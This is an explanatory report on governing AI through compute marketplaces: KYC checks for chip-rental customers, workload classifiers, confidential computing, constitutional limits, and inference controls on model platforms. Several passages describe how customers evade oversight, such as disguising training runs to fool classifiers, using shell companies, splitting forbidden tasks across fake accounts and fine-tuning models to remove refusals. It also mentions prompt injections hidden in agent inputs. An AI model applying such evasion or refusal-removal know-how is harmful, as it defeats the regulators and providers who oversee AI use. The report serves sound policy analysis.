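# Compute Marketplaces as a Site of AI Governance, and Which Adversaries They Can Constrain

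## What is a compute marketplace, and who are its adversaries?

A compute marketplace is the set of firms, brokers and platforms through which customers rent chips for artificial intelligence (AI), or buy access to AI models that run on someone else's chips. "Compute" means processing power. The sellers know who pays them, meter what each customer uses and can close an account, so governments and researchers have proposed regulating AI partly through them. How well that works depends on whom a rule targets. An individual with a stolen payment card, a company barred by export law from buying advanced chips, and an intelligence service have very different ways to evade a provider's controls.

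### Training, inference and rented chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides the life of an AI system into development and deployment. In development, engineers design a neural network, train it on a large body of data and then enhance it, for instance with a shorter round of training on new examples, called fine-tuning. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and uses more computation than any other step of development. In deployment, the finished model answers requests, a process called inference, and an operator can run many copies at once.

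The division matters for regulation because most compute rules apply to training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) argues that this leaves a growing gap. An operator can get more out of a finished model by letting it attempt a problem many times, reason at greater length, or use tools and memory provided by surrounding software. The extra computation sometimes uses as much compute as a small training run, but training thresholds don't include it.

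Both kinds of work run on AI chips, which are high-end data-centre processors descended from the graphics processing units that gamers use. According to *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024), a leading training run needs tens of thousands of these chips working as a single system. That requires fast links between the chips and a large, steady supply of power. Few developers own such a cluster. A training run needs all its chips at once for some weeks or months, while demand for inference rises and falls by the hour, so a provider with many customers can keep the same chips busy. Heim and colleagues wrote that, as of March 2024, almost every start-up working on advanced AI had entered a "compute partnership" with one of the large American technology companies. One of these start-ups was Mistral, which had presented itself as a European champion.

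### The parts of the market

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest cloud firms. They rent out AI chips alongside storage and ordinary computing, and they sell access to finished models. Google also designs chips and trains its own models, so a single company can be a chip designer, cloud provider, model developer and model seller.

Specialised chip-rental firms such as CoreWeave and Lambda sell mainly AI capacity. The customer gets a machine or a cluster and installs its own software, and the provider doesn't need to know which model runs on it. Brokers such as Vast.ai own few or none of the chips they offer. They list other people's idle machines and take a share of the price. When a customer rents through a broker, one business may hold the payment details while another houses the machine, and neither can see the whole transaction.

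Model-access platforms run the model themselves, on their own or rented chips, and sell its answers, usually through a programming interface that lets the customer's software send requests. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their own models this way. Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI offer models from several developers, so a customer can use Anthropic's Claude through Anthropic, Bedrock or Vertex AI, each of which has its own terms and filters.

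Decentralised networks pool chips that belong to many separate owners. Ansari names Petals, Bittensor, Gensyn and Together AI, and describes networks that split one request among machines in different places whose operators have no reason to trust each other. Together AI fits this list less well, since it also rents out clusters and hosts models much as an ordinary company does. Training can be distributed too. Ansari's earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at normal internet speeds. In one such run, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can keep pace with the largest centralised runs. Where they do work, a regulator has no single operator to send an order to.

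Heim and colleagues describe the provision of compute as significantly concentrated, though less so than chip design, chipmaking equipment and fabrication. Ansari writes of a "four-vendor concentration" in the supply of the most advanced inference, with thousands of developers downstream. His four are Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Vertex AI, the same four whose documentation he studied. He left out Microsoft's hosting of OpenAI models because it overlapped. The number therefore reflects his sample more than market share. It is also weak evidence about concentration in chip rental, where a customer rejected by the biggest clouds would try smaller firms and brokers next.

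More broadly, the literature does not match the market well. Ansari's rating of "marketplace governance" covers cloud platforms that route requests to models, and all twenty controls he rates operate at inference. A favourable rating for those platforms does not apply to a firm that rents out bare machines. Chip rental appears mainly in the April paper, where checking a customer's identity and cutting off its access are two of twenty hardware-related controls.

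Some AI use happens outside the market. Anyone with enough hardware can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the trained weights, and run it privately without a provider. This is called self-hosting.

### Why compute is a candidate for control

Data, algorithms and trained models are hard to withhold because they are information, which people can easily copy. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. They list as a fourth property that a few firms dominate several key steps in making AI chips. According to Heim and colleagues, that concentration makes compute even easier to detect and withhold.

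Large-scale AI compute is detectable because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Smaller training runs are harder to detect. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day according to a figure Ansari cites, an average of 150 kilowatts, which would hardly stand out on a big data centre's meter. Power draw alone also cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study that measured how often power-based detection would raise a false alarm. A provider can tell more than an outside observer because it took the order and knows which chips it allocated.

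Excludability means that someone can keep a particular user away from the chips. Sastry and colleagues derive this from the physical nature of hardware, since a buyer cannot use a chip that the seller withholds. A seller can refuse a buyer only once, at the sale, whereas a rental provider can refuse a customer at sign-up or at any hour after that. But rental also lets a customer abroad use chips over a network without the chips crossing a border, which leaves customs officers with nothing to inspect.

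Compute is quantifiable because chips have known speeds and providers bill for time. The unit for a training run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers. The unit for rental is the chip-hour. A simple product connects them:

total FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. At 40% utilisation, a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the rating of Nvidia's H100, yields about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. At this rate, a developer would reach that threshold after about 7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for 29 days. The provider can get the chip-hours from its own invoices and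 the peak speed from a data sheet, but it has to estimate utilisation. If it assumes 40% and the true figure is 20%, its estimate of total FLOP will be double the true amount. The calculation also doesn't show whether the customer trained a new model or served an old one.

The strongest doubts about compute as a point of control concern how quickly training is becoming more efficient. Ansari estimates that the training compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls roughly threefold a year on the most demanding benchmarks. If that rate held for four years, the job that took 7 million chip-hours would take under 90,000, or about 120 chips for a month, even if chips did not improve. An order of that size would draw no attention. Heim and colleagues accept that efficiency makes any given capability harder to detect and to withhold, but they argue that the most capable models at any moment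 will still come from a few actors with enormous clusters, as long as adding compute continues to improve performance.

Both claims can be true, and which matters more depends on the danger. Compute remains a usable means of controlling frontier systems, but each year it becomes less useful for controlling a fixed capability, such as help with a particular kind of weapon. For some specialised systems it was never much use. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the figure Heim and colleagues give for models like GPT-4. A limit low enough to catch a dangerous system of that size would also catch many harmless ones.

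### Who counts as an adversary

In this literature, an adversary is anyone a rule is meant to stop, whether or not they are committing a crime or intend harm. A Chinese company that rents advanced chips in a third country may break no law where it operates and may want the chips for a shopping assistant, but it is still an adversary with respect to an American rule that limits Chinese access to such chips. A developer that would rather not report a training run is likewise an adversary with respect to a rule that requires reporting.

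Researchers sort adversaries by capability, but they do not cut the scale at the same points. In his April paper, Ansari distinguishes three tiers according to how each might attack a control built into a chip:

- Tier 1 consists of commercial actors "seeking to evade licensing costs or reporting requirements". They mostly work through software, by altering a chip's firmware, disguising a workload or exploiting a flaw in the way the chip checks its licence.
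- Tier 2 consists of well-resourced non-state actors "operating in permissive jurisdictions". They can add selective physical attacks, such as reading secrets from a chip's power consumption or disturbing its voltage at the moment it verifies a licence.
- Tier 3 consists of nation states with specialised semiconductor laboratories. They can open a chip and edit its circuits, though not for thousands of chips at a time, and the greater danger is that they corrupt the design or the factory.

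For tiers 1 and 2, he argues, a control need only make evasion more expensive than compliance. For tier 3, it should leave evidence that inspectors can find later. These standards assume that the adversary physically has the chip. Someone who rents computing time from a data centre never touches the hardware, so they benefit from money, false identities and patience, but not from a laboratory that can edit circuits.

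The September paper drops the named actors. Ansari instead separates low, medium and high capability by "resource scale", with examples ranging from casual misuse towards the bottom to intelligence services and "sophisticated criminal networks" at the top. These tiers do not match the April ones, although he presents them as an extension. A company trying to avoid a reporting duty sits in the lowest April tier because it is unlikely to attack a chip physically. But it may have thousands of chips and a legal department, which would put it at least in the middle of the September scale. Criminal networks fit the middle tier in April but appear in the top one in September.

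A third scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a study by the American research institute RAND of how to protect a model's weights from theft. Its five levels of "operational capacity" run from opportunistic criminals, often motivated by money, to highly resourced operations by nation states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft set of security requirements against adversaries at the top of this range. It describes operations comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years and up to $1 billion on the task and use infrastructure and access that a state has developed over decades.

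RAND's scale grades an operation, whereas Ansari's tiers grade an actor. The difference matters for rental because a state that wants a few hundred chips for a month can have an employee rent them with a shell company and a credit card. The purchase would then look like a small firm's, however sophisticated an operation the state could have mounted. RAND's scale also measures the ability to break in and steal, while most adversaries of a compute marketplace want to rent compute as customers.

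From here on, low capability means individuals and small groups, medium means companies and organised groups (including criminal ones), and high means states. The tiers describe what an actor could do if it chose to. The table shows how the other schemes fit these tiers, loosely in places.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Ansari, April 2026 | Ansari, September 2026 | RAND, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
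| Low | Individuals, small groups | No equivalent | Low | Bottom of the scale: opportunistic criminals |
| Medium | Companies, organised groups | Commercial actors; well-resourced non-state actors | Medium, though he places sophisticated criminal networks in high | Roughly the middle of the scale |
| High | States | Nation states | High | Top of the scale: highly resourced state operations |

In the September scheme, Ansari combines the three capability tiers with four roles, which gives twelve kinds of adversary. The developer trains the model. The deployer, or integrator, serves it to others, and as an adversary might lie about which model is running. The user sends it requests, and might try to persuade it to ignore its restrictions or split a forbidden task across many fake accounts. The fine-tuner modifies a model after its release, for example to remove its refusals, or builds software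 around it that extends what it can do. The roles need to be separated because different parties often fill them. The company that trained a model may have no contact with the one that serves it, and neither may know who the user is.

One organisation can hold several roles at once. A firm that downloads an open-weight model, retrains it on rented chips and offers it to clients is both fine-tuner and deployer, and the company renting it the chips may know it only as an account with a large bill. The September paper gives the developer role little attention, because controls at inference come too late to act on training. Ansari marks controls "not applicable" in 45 of the 60 places where he could rate one against a developer. But developers are among the most important customers of a firm that rents out chips.

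The deployer role needs the most care because Ansari also uses it for the operator of the inference platform, which makes a model-access platform a possible adversary as well as a possible enforcer. Proposals to govern AI through marketplaces assume that the provider keeps honest records, applies the filters it advertises and turns away the customers it should. A provider that earns revenue from those customers has a financial reason not to do these things.

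## What can a provider that rents out chips see and stop?

Suppose a company asks a cloud firm for 10,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, linked into one cluster, for 30 days. The cloud firm has never dealt with the company. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) names four roles the cloud firm could play in such a rental. As a securer, it protects the customer's model and data from theft. As a record keeper, it stores information on who rented what. As a verifier, it checks that customers are who they claim to be and are doing what they declared. As an enforcer, it refuses or cuts off service. The paper rates record keeping and closing accounts as "highly feasible" with tools providers already have. Verification is harder because it depends on what the provider can observe.

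### The application

When the company opens an account, the provider records names, email addresses, telephone numbers, card or bank details, and often a tax number or an identity document. It also logs the IP addresses and devices the company's staff connect from. Heim and colleagues drew this list from the privacy policies of six providers, including Amazon, Microsoft, and smaller firms such as FluidStack and Lambda. Providers collect this information to get paid and to catch fraud. It is weak evidence of who controls the company, since a customer can falsify much of it or rent through a shell company.

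*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a know-your-customer (KYC) check modelled on the one banks carry out. The provider would ask a company for proof of incorporation, a registered address, a tax number and a list of directors. It would also identify every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it, and record that person's date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number. It would then check the answers against government registries, and ask what the company wants the chips for and whether it will sublet them.

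Some answers would require the provider to report the customer to the government. The warning signs Egan and Heim suggest include being on an American sanctions or export-control list, strong ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, and a request for far more compute than leading models need.

The check would apply only to large customers, defined by a threshold of total FLOP. Egan and Heim propose starting with the amount used to train models such as GPT-4 and reviewing the threshold regularly. They expect most of these customers to be obvious from the start, because an order worth tens of millions of dollars usually involves negotiations with a sales team, and a customer that needs thousands of scarce chips has to ask well in advance. For customers whose use grows gradually, the provider would keep a running count of chip-hours, with warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the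 threshold. Anyone who reached the threshold without completing the check would lose access.

Banking is a mixed precedent for customer checks. Egan and Heim write that American regulators left the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act unenforced from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty on the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. By one estimate, complying with financial-crime rules cost American institutions $40.7 billion in 2022. A compute scheme should be much cheaper because it would cover so few customers, but for the same reason it would miss most of the market. A customer that rents 100 chips for a week uses at most about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP at 40% utilisation, which would not come close to triggering a check.

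Because few customers exceed the threshold, the provider can investigate each of them more closely. Heim and colleagues point to the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. They think this may be necessary when a well-funded customer is hiding its identity. Collecting documents alone would be a poor defence against such a customer, particularly now that AI tools can produce convincing forgeries.

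### Counting the computation

Once the cluster is running, the provider has better evidence than the application form gave it. The table summarises the data that Heim and colleagues found that providers collect, and how a customer might distort it.

| Data | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
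| Power draw, traffic between machines | Usually, for maintenance | Yes, probably at a cost in efficiency |
| Activity of chips and memory inside each machine | Some providers do | Yes, probably at a cost in efficiency |
| Code, training data, settings of the training run | No, by design | Not applicable |

The second row is enough to estimate total computation. At 40% utilisation, the company's 10,000 chips would reach the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after 29 days and about 7 million chip-hours. The 50% warning would come after about 14 days and the 80% warning after 23. The run would cost about $14 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour, and about $28 million at $4.

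Heim and colleagues call this a theoretical estimate because it relies on an assumed utilisation. A cautious provider could get an upper limit by assuming 100%, in which case the company could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in under 12 days. An empirical estimate uses measurements instead. AI chips have performance counters that record, for instance, how many instructions they have executed. The flow of data to and from memory also indicates how heavily a chip is being used. Power draw helps too, but it does not rise in proportion to speed, so the provider has to calibrate it for each type of machine.

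The measurements a provider can take depend on the kind of rental. On a virtual machine, the provider runs its own software, called a hypervisor, underneath the customer's. On a "bare metal" machine, the customer controls all the software, and the provider can only observe the machine from outside, mainly through its network traffic and electricity use. Firms that specialise in renting out bare metal machines may therefore know less about a job than a large cloud firm would.

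Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s, running for 90 days at 34% utilisation, to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in a since-revoked American executive order. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 38,000 would be enough for the same duration and utilisation. A rule that applied only to clusters of 60,000 chips or more would therefore miss some of the runs it was meant to catch.

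Even an exact total would include everything the customer ran, including experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total use can be two to four times what the final training run needs, so the company might pass 10²⁵ FLOP without using that much to train any single model. A business that only served a finished model, on 1,000 chips at the same utilisation, would pass the threshold in about 290 days if the count never restarted. The total is more reliable for ruling customers out, because a customer whose total is below the threshold cannot have trained a model above it on that provider's chips alone.

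### Telling training from other work

An order for thousands of chips with fast links between them suggests that the customer is an AI developer, because few others want so many. The pattern of use can then help show whether the customer is training a model or running one for users. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to keep its chips working at a fairly constant rate, send data between machines in regular patterns, and exchange little with the outside internet. A service that answers users' requests has to communicate with those users, and its load rises and falls with demand. In interviews with six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024, the researchers learned that providers often already measure chip use and network traffic to improve their service.

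Software can learn to recognise the patterns. In 2022, researchers released the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains measurements from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. The result that policy papers cite most comes from classifiers trained on these data. According to Heim and colleagues, they reached 95% accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads across ten model architectures. Ansari describes the same result as 95% accuracy "in identifying AI training", which is a stronger claim. A classifier that can tell one type of neural network from another may not be able to tell training from inference, which is the distinction a compute threshold depends on.

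Heim and colleagues also caution that most of this research used labelled jobs that the researchers ran themselves, probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and tested only a few hardware configurations. They add that an error rate of 5% could be too high for a system that reports people to a regulator. Suppose the law requires a provider to report ten of its 1,000 large jobs, and its classifier misjudges 5% of the reportable jobs and 5% of the rest. The classifier would catch nine or ten of the reportable jobs and wrongly flag about 50 others.

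None of this involves a customer trying to fool the classifier. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested accuracy against workloads disguised as something else. He rated classification as deployable now where customers cooperate, but only as "near-term" where they don't, which on his scale means engineering work remains. The 2022 figure therefore shows what is possible with willing customers, but it is little evidence of how accurate classification would be for a company with something to hide.

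A customer could disguise training by using unusual number formats, generating false traffic to outside networks, or choosing an algorithm that leaves chips partly idle. Each of these makes the run less efficient. If a disguise lengthened the company's run by a fifth, it would add about $3 million at $2 per chip-hour. That would probably deter a firm that only wants to avoid filing a report, but a firm that cannot legally get the chips any other way might accept the cost.

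The patterns these classifiers rely on also change when no one is trying to deceive the provider, because they depend on the model's design and the training method. A classifier that identifies training by heavy, regular traffic between machines could misclassify newer methods that synchronise rarely, such as the one used to train INTELLECT-1. Providers would have to keep collecting examples and retraining their classifiers.

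Heim and colleagues suggest using the classifier alongside customer declarations and staff investigations. The provider would list which of its hardware configurations are large enough for frontier training. Customers who rent one of these would declare their intended use, and the provider would compare the declaration with the measurements. If the two disagreed, or if the classifier was unsure, staff would investigate and could ask the customer for an explanation, much as a bank asks about an odd transfer. This makes a classifier with a 5% error rate more acceptable, because staff would look into a wrong flag before reporting the customer.

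### Security and confidential computing

While the job runs, the provider is also supposed to protect the model from theft. It guards the buildings, updates the chips' built-in software, separates customers from one another and operates the firewalls. The customer remains responsible for its own code, data and staff accounts. Heim and colleagues judge that if both sides follow good practice, this arrangement is likely to stop most opportunistic attackers but is almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hacking groups. They suggest that regulators set stricter standards for providers able to host frontier training.

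Recent evidence suggests that providers differ in how prepared they are for security threats. The Atlantic Council (2026), an American think tank, warned that newer clouds specialising in AI may lack the mature security operations of the largest firms, and that customers short of chips may accept weaker protection to get them sooner. It also found that cloud firms do not fully disclose flaws in their services that they can fix without the customer's help. In 2024 Microsoft and Google committed to publishing the critical ones, but each firm decides which flaws count as critical. This makes it hard for customers and regulators to compare providers' security.

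Customers may also want protection from the provider. Ordinary encryption covers data in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt data to process it. Confidential computing protects data during processing by running the job in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the hardware whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. Nvidia's H100 and data-centre processors from AMD and Intel have such environments. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell confidential computing and let customers keep their own encryption keys. Amazon's technicians maintain the machines through a restricted set of commands that give no access to customer data.

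Confidential computing makes the provider better at securing customers' work but worse at verifying what they do. Without it, a provider that has promised not to look at a customer's code may still be able to do so if a court orders it. With it, the provider would first have to build a way in. The provider still knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, and it can measure the electricity they draw and the volume of traffic that crosses its network, so it can still estimate total FLOP. But it can no longer check which model the customer trained, or on what data.

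A customer could also use the same hardware to produce an attestation, a cryptographically signed statement about what ran on which chip. This could show a regulator that the customer had run a required safety test or left out a forbidden dataset, without revealing anything else. In 2024 Heim and colleagues wrote that developers had yet to fully validate these techniques in commercial use, and that checks on training were less developed than checks on finished models. In 2026 Ansari still counted cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms. A dishonest customer would have no reason to volunteer such a proof, so a provider or regulator would have to make it a condition of the rental.

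### The constitutional objection

Lu, a recent Stanford law graduate writing in a Harvard law journal, argues that the American constitution would probably forbid the government from ordering providers to look inside their customers' jobs, but would permit some other orders to providers.

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, and it covers a private company's search only if the company is acting as the government's agent. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a case about images of child abuse, a federal appeals court held that Google was not an agent when it scanned users' files, because the law required it to report what it found but not to search. A law that compelled cloud firms to inspect training data would differ because it would require the search itself. Lu found no public sign that the leading providers already inspect training data for their own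 purposes, so they would struggle to claim an independent business reason for doing so.

Much then depends on whether the customer could reasonably expect privacy. Customers probably can't expect it for billing records. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that callers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the telephone company. Lu reasons that the same applies to usage logs and the amount of compute a customer buys.

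Legal protection for encrypted content is more contested. One view is that encrypted content is like the contents of a locked container, which the Fourth Amendment protects. The legal scholar Orin Kerr rejected this in 2001, arguing that encrypting a text is like translating it into another language, which has never earned a text such protection. Lu sides with the first view, relying on later mobile phone rulings in which the Supreme Court recognised that digital records can reveal far more than physical ones. But courts have not decided the question for encrypted data in the cloud, and they disagree about whether customers give up their privacy when they accept a provider's terms of service.

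The First Amendment also restricts the government's power to compel speech. Courts generally let the government require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if the burden is reasonable. A report that a customer used 7 million chip-hours would very likely qualify. A report on whether the customer's model could help with cyberattacks would require the provider to make a judgement, so courts might apply a stricter test. Lu thinks that forcing a provider to write software that defeats its own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. A similar question arose in 2016, when a judge ordered Apple to help unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI found another way into the phone before the courts settled it.

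Egan and Heim would reply that their scheme needs none of this access, because the customer's order already specifies the type of cluster, the links between its chips and the hours of use. The provider can therefore apply the threshold without seeing any code or data. Lu largely agrees, and recommends that governments limit themselves to objective usage figures and transaction records. The constitutional objection therefore has little force against a KYC check triggered by chip-hours.

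Billing data are sufficient for that rule only because it requires so little information. They show that a customer had enough compute to train a very large model, but not what the model can do, and some proposed rules have depended on a model's capabilities. A draft American regulation of January 2024, for example, would have required providers to report large models trained by foreign customers if the models had capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Lu concedes that monitoring may be less useful when regulators receive less information.

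Some providers collect the measurements that a classifier needs, such as chip activity inside each machine, and others don't. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that these measurements might expose details of a customer's data. The argument from *Smith* is strongest for records that a company already keeps for ordinary business, so a provider that began reading its customers' chip counters only because a law told it to would have a harder time making it.

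### Cutting the customer off

Suppose the company reaches the threshold on day 29 and has not completed its KYC check. The provider can close the account, as it already does when customers break its terms. It also has milder options, such as stopping a single job, slowing access, or reducing the number of chips while it investigates. Egan and Heim regard this flexibility as the main advantage over export controls.

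The provider lacks instructions. Heim and colleagues say that governments would have to set rules for when a developer may use compute on a given scale, create formal channels between providers and regulators, and settle who has authority to decide. They also call for an appeals process. At $2 per chip-hour, mistakenly suspending the company's cluster would idle $480,000 worth of computing a day. A provider that risked losing both that income and the customer would be slow to act on a doubtful signal unless the law protected it or punished it for waiting.

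Timing also matters, because developers usually save copies of a model's weights during training, and a customer can move those copies to storage elsewhere. If the provider waits until day 29, the company may already have nearly everything it wanted, and closing the account won't recover it. A check completed before the cluster starts, or at the latest by the 50% warning, would prevent much more.

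A provider can refuse service to an account, but Heim and colleagues find that it cannot block a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. Someone who lost one account for running a prohibited model could load the same model from another, and only the identity check could prevent this.

All these controls work best when the provider and the developer are separate businesses. Heim and colleagues warn that providers and developers that are close partners or part of one company, as at Google, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both gain from rapid progress. For these cases, they suggest direct inspections, whistleblower schemes and licences for providers.

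## What can a platform that sells access to models see and stop?

Unlike a firm that rents out chips, a model-access platform knows which model is running and can read each request and response. It can block either and measure how much each customer uses the model. The customer never holds the weights, so closing the account ends the customer's access unless the weights are public or another platform sells the same model.

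Confidential computing does not yet prevent platforms from seeing customers' requests. Ansari found that, as of May 2026, none of the four platforms he studied let customers send requests to a model running inside a sealed hardware environment.

Lu's constitutional objection to inspection is also weaker here, because model platforms already scan prompts for their own purposes, which puts them closer to Google's position in *Miller*. But Ansari considers a duty to monitor queries legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and says it is unsettled whether European and American privacy law would allow monitoring detailed enough to be useful.

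### Buying capability at the time of use

Control over a finished model would matter less if training settled what the model could do. Suppose a model solves a certain programming problem in 5% of attempts, and the customer can recognise a correct answer by running a test. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

Twenty attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give more than 99%. The customer gets a better result by using a hundred times the computation, with no further training. In practice the attempts are not independent, since a model that misunderstands a problem tends to misunderstand it again, so the gains can level off. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) treats these plateaus as the main limit on increasing capability this way, but includes one result that had not plateaued after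 a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

Ansari suggests that a capability which needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass may need only 10²⁴ if the model can reason for longer or try repeatedly. He gives no measurement to support the hundredfold reduction, but there is good evidence that more computation at answer time can replace some training. A developer could use this to stay under the European threshold, which counts only training compute.

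*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests keeping a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for all models and adding a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models given further training to benefit from heavy computation during use. Identifying those models is difficult. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), point out that this further training can need very little data or compute, so a chip-rental firm might not notice it.

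Their own proposal is a score that counts both kinds of compute:

score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

With equal weights and logarithms to base 10, a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP that uses 10¹⁵ on a task scores 41, and so does one trained on 10²⁴ that uses 10¹⁷. They call the measure imperfect. A regulator would have to choose the weights, and the second term isn't fixed when training ends, because customers decide how much computation to buy with each request. The platform that serves the request can therefore measure a figure that the developer could not report in advance.

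### One request and ten controls

Ansari rates ten of the twenty inference controls he studied as levers for a marketplace, meaning they are central to what a platform can do on its own authority. Suppose a small software firm in Lyon uses Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through Vertex AI, which Google now calls the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The firm investigates bug reports with an agent it has built, a program in which the model can operate other software. A client sends a report with a screenshot, and the agent has to find the fault, run a test and propose a fix.

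Google classes Fable as "Advanced AI", and Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* requires customers to accept extra terms before sending any request to such models. Someone with authority to bind the customer must accept the terms once for each project, and the customer's administrators can withhold permission to accept them from other staff. This licence is a contract, so it gives Google grounds to act later but little information about the customer.

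When the agent sends its request, Google can tell which account it came from. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief, requests to Claude on Google's platform inherit the project's access permissions and network settings. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of prompts and responses for 30 days by default. Ansari calls tying a request to an account "authenticated account identity" and says it falls short of a full KYC check. It doesn't establish who owns the firm or identify the firm's client, who wrote the bug report and has no account with Google.

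Regional restriction determines where the request may go. The firm can choose a regional, multi-region or global endpoint, which is the address its software sends requests to. If it had bought directly from Anthropic in May 2026, it could have chosen only "us" or "global", so it couldn't have required its data to stay in France. A platform can also refuse whole countries. OpenAI, for example, serves only those on a published list. Ansari notes that the regional settings record where a platform admitted and routed a request, but don't prove where the chip that processed it was.

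Rate limits cap how quickly a customer can query a model. Anthropic allowed customers in its lowest tier 50 requests a minute, or about 72,000 a day, and those in its fourth tier 4,000 a minute, or about 5.8 million a day. Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI move up mainly by paying more. The lowest of OpenAI's five paid tiers requires $5 in total payments, and the highest requires $1,000. The limits therefore slow a new account, but a customer with money can soon raise them.

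Filters then check the screenshot and text, and later the model's answer. If Anthropic's classifiers flag the content, the agent receives a refusal in a standard form that its software can recognise. Filters differ greatly between vendors, so a fuller comparison follows below.

If the request passes, the model may call for a test by returning a structured message that names a tool and its inputs, which other software then carries out. Action permissions govern these messages. Anthropic can enforce the format the firm has declared, for example that a tool takes a file name and a number, but the firm decides which tools to offer, and Anthropic does not approve them individually. For agents that operate a computer screen, Anthropic also runs a classifier that looks for prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads. When it finds one, it steers the model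 to ask the user before continuing. Customers can opt out of this check.

Cryptographic signatures let a platform detect whether a customer has tampered with the record of what the model did. Each time the agent asks for the next step, it sends back the conversation so far, which the firm's software could have altered. Anthropic signs the model's reasoning so that it can confirm, when the reasoning comes back, that Claude produced it. Google's equivalent for its Gemini 3 models also covers tool calls, and Gemini 3 Pro returns an error if a required signature is missing. OpenAI checks the structure of a tool call but does not sign it. A regulator that suspected the platform itself would need a way to verify what the platform did, which these signatures do not provide.

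The test should run in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which faulty or malicious code cannot reach the firm's other systems. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents includes one, with its own files and command line, and Google has a tool that runs Python code in a sandbox. Customers who use Anthropic's command-line and file-editing tools have to provide the isolation themselves. A platform can hardly enforce a sandbox that its customer builds and runs, so it has the most control where it hosts the tools as well as the model.

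Platforms meter and bill usage in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Anthropic counts input, output and reasoning tokens separately, and shows how much of the input it had stored from earlier requests. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per token for each parameter it uses. If a model uses 100 billion parameters, 5,000 tokens take about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 500,000 take about 10¹⁷. The platform can convert tokens to FLOP because it knows the model's size. A regulator that received only the token counts often could not, since leading developers tend to keep their models' sizes secret.

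If Google's classifiers flag the firm's requests, Google's staff may examine them and ask for an explanation. As a last resort, Google can respond to severe or repeated abuse by suspending the firm's access to the model platform or to Google Cloud as a whole, which might host its databases and website. In a statement on child safety, Anthropic lists warnings, changes to prompts, account restrictions and bans as enforcement measures, and says it coordinates enforcement with other platforms that host its models. Ansari found that Anthropic had not published its full criteria for suspending a customer or documented an appeals process. Wrongful suspension could therefore be as hard to contest on a model platform as in chip rental.

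### Two companies' rules on one request

The Lyon firm's request has to satisfy both Anthropic and Google. According to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, Google screens images sent to any Anthropic model it hosts for child sexual abuse material, separately from Anthropic's own filters. The screenshot would go through this check, but the check covers only images that customers send, so it adds nothing to Anthropic's control of text.

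Google's logging is more extensive. Google Cloud's abuse-monitoring page, *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, provides for Google to store every prompt to and response from other developers' Advanced AI models for up to 30 days. Google and the model's developer both scan these logs with automated tools. The designation covers all versions of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and four families of OpenAI models, including Astra. To use Fable 5, a customer must also agree to share the data with Anthropic.

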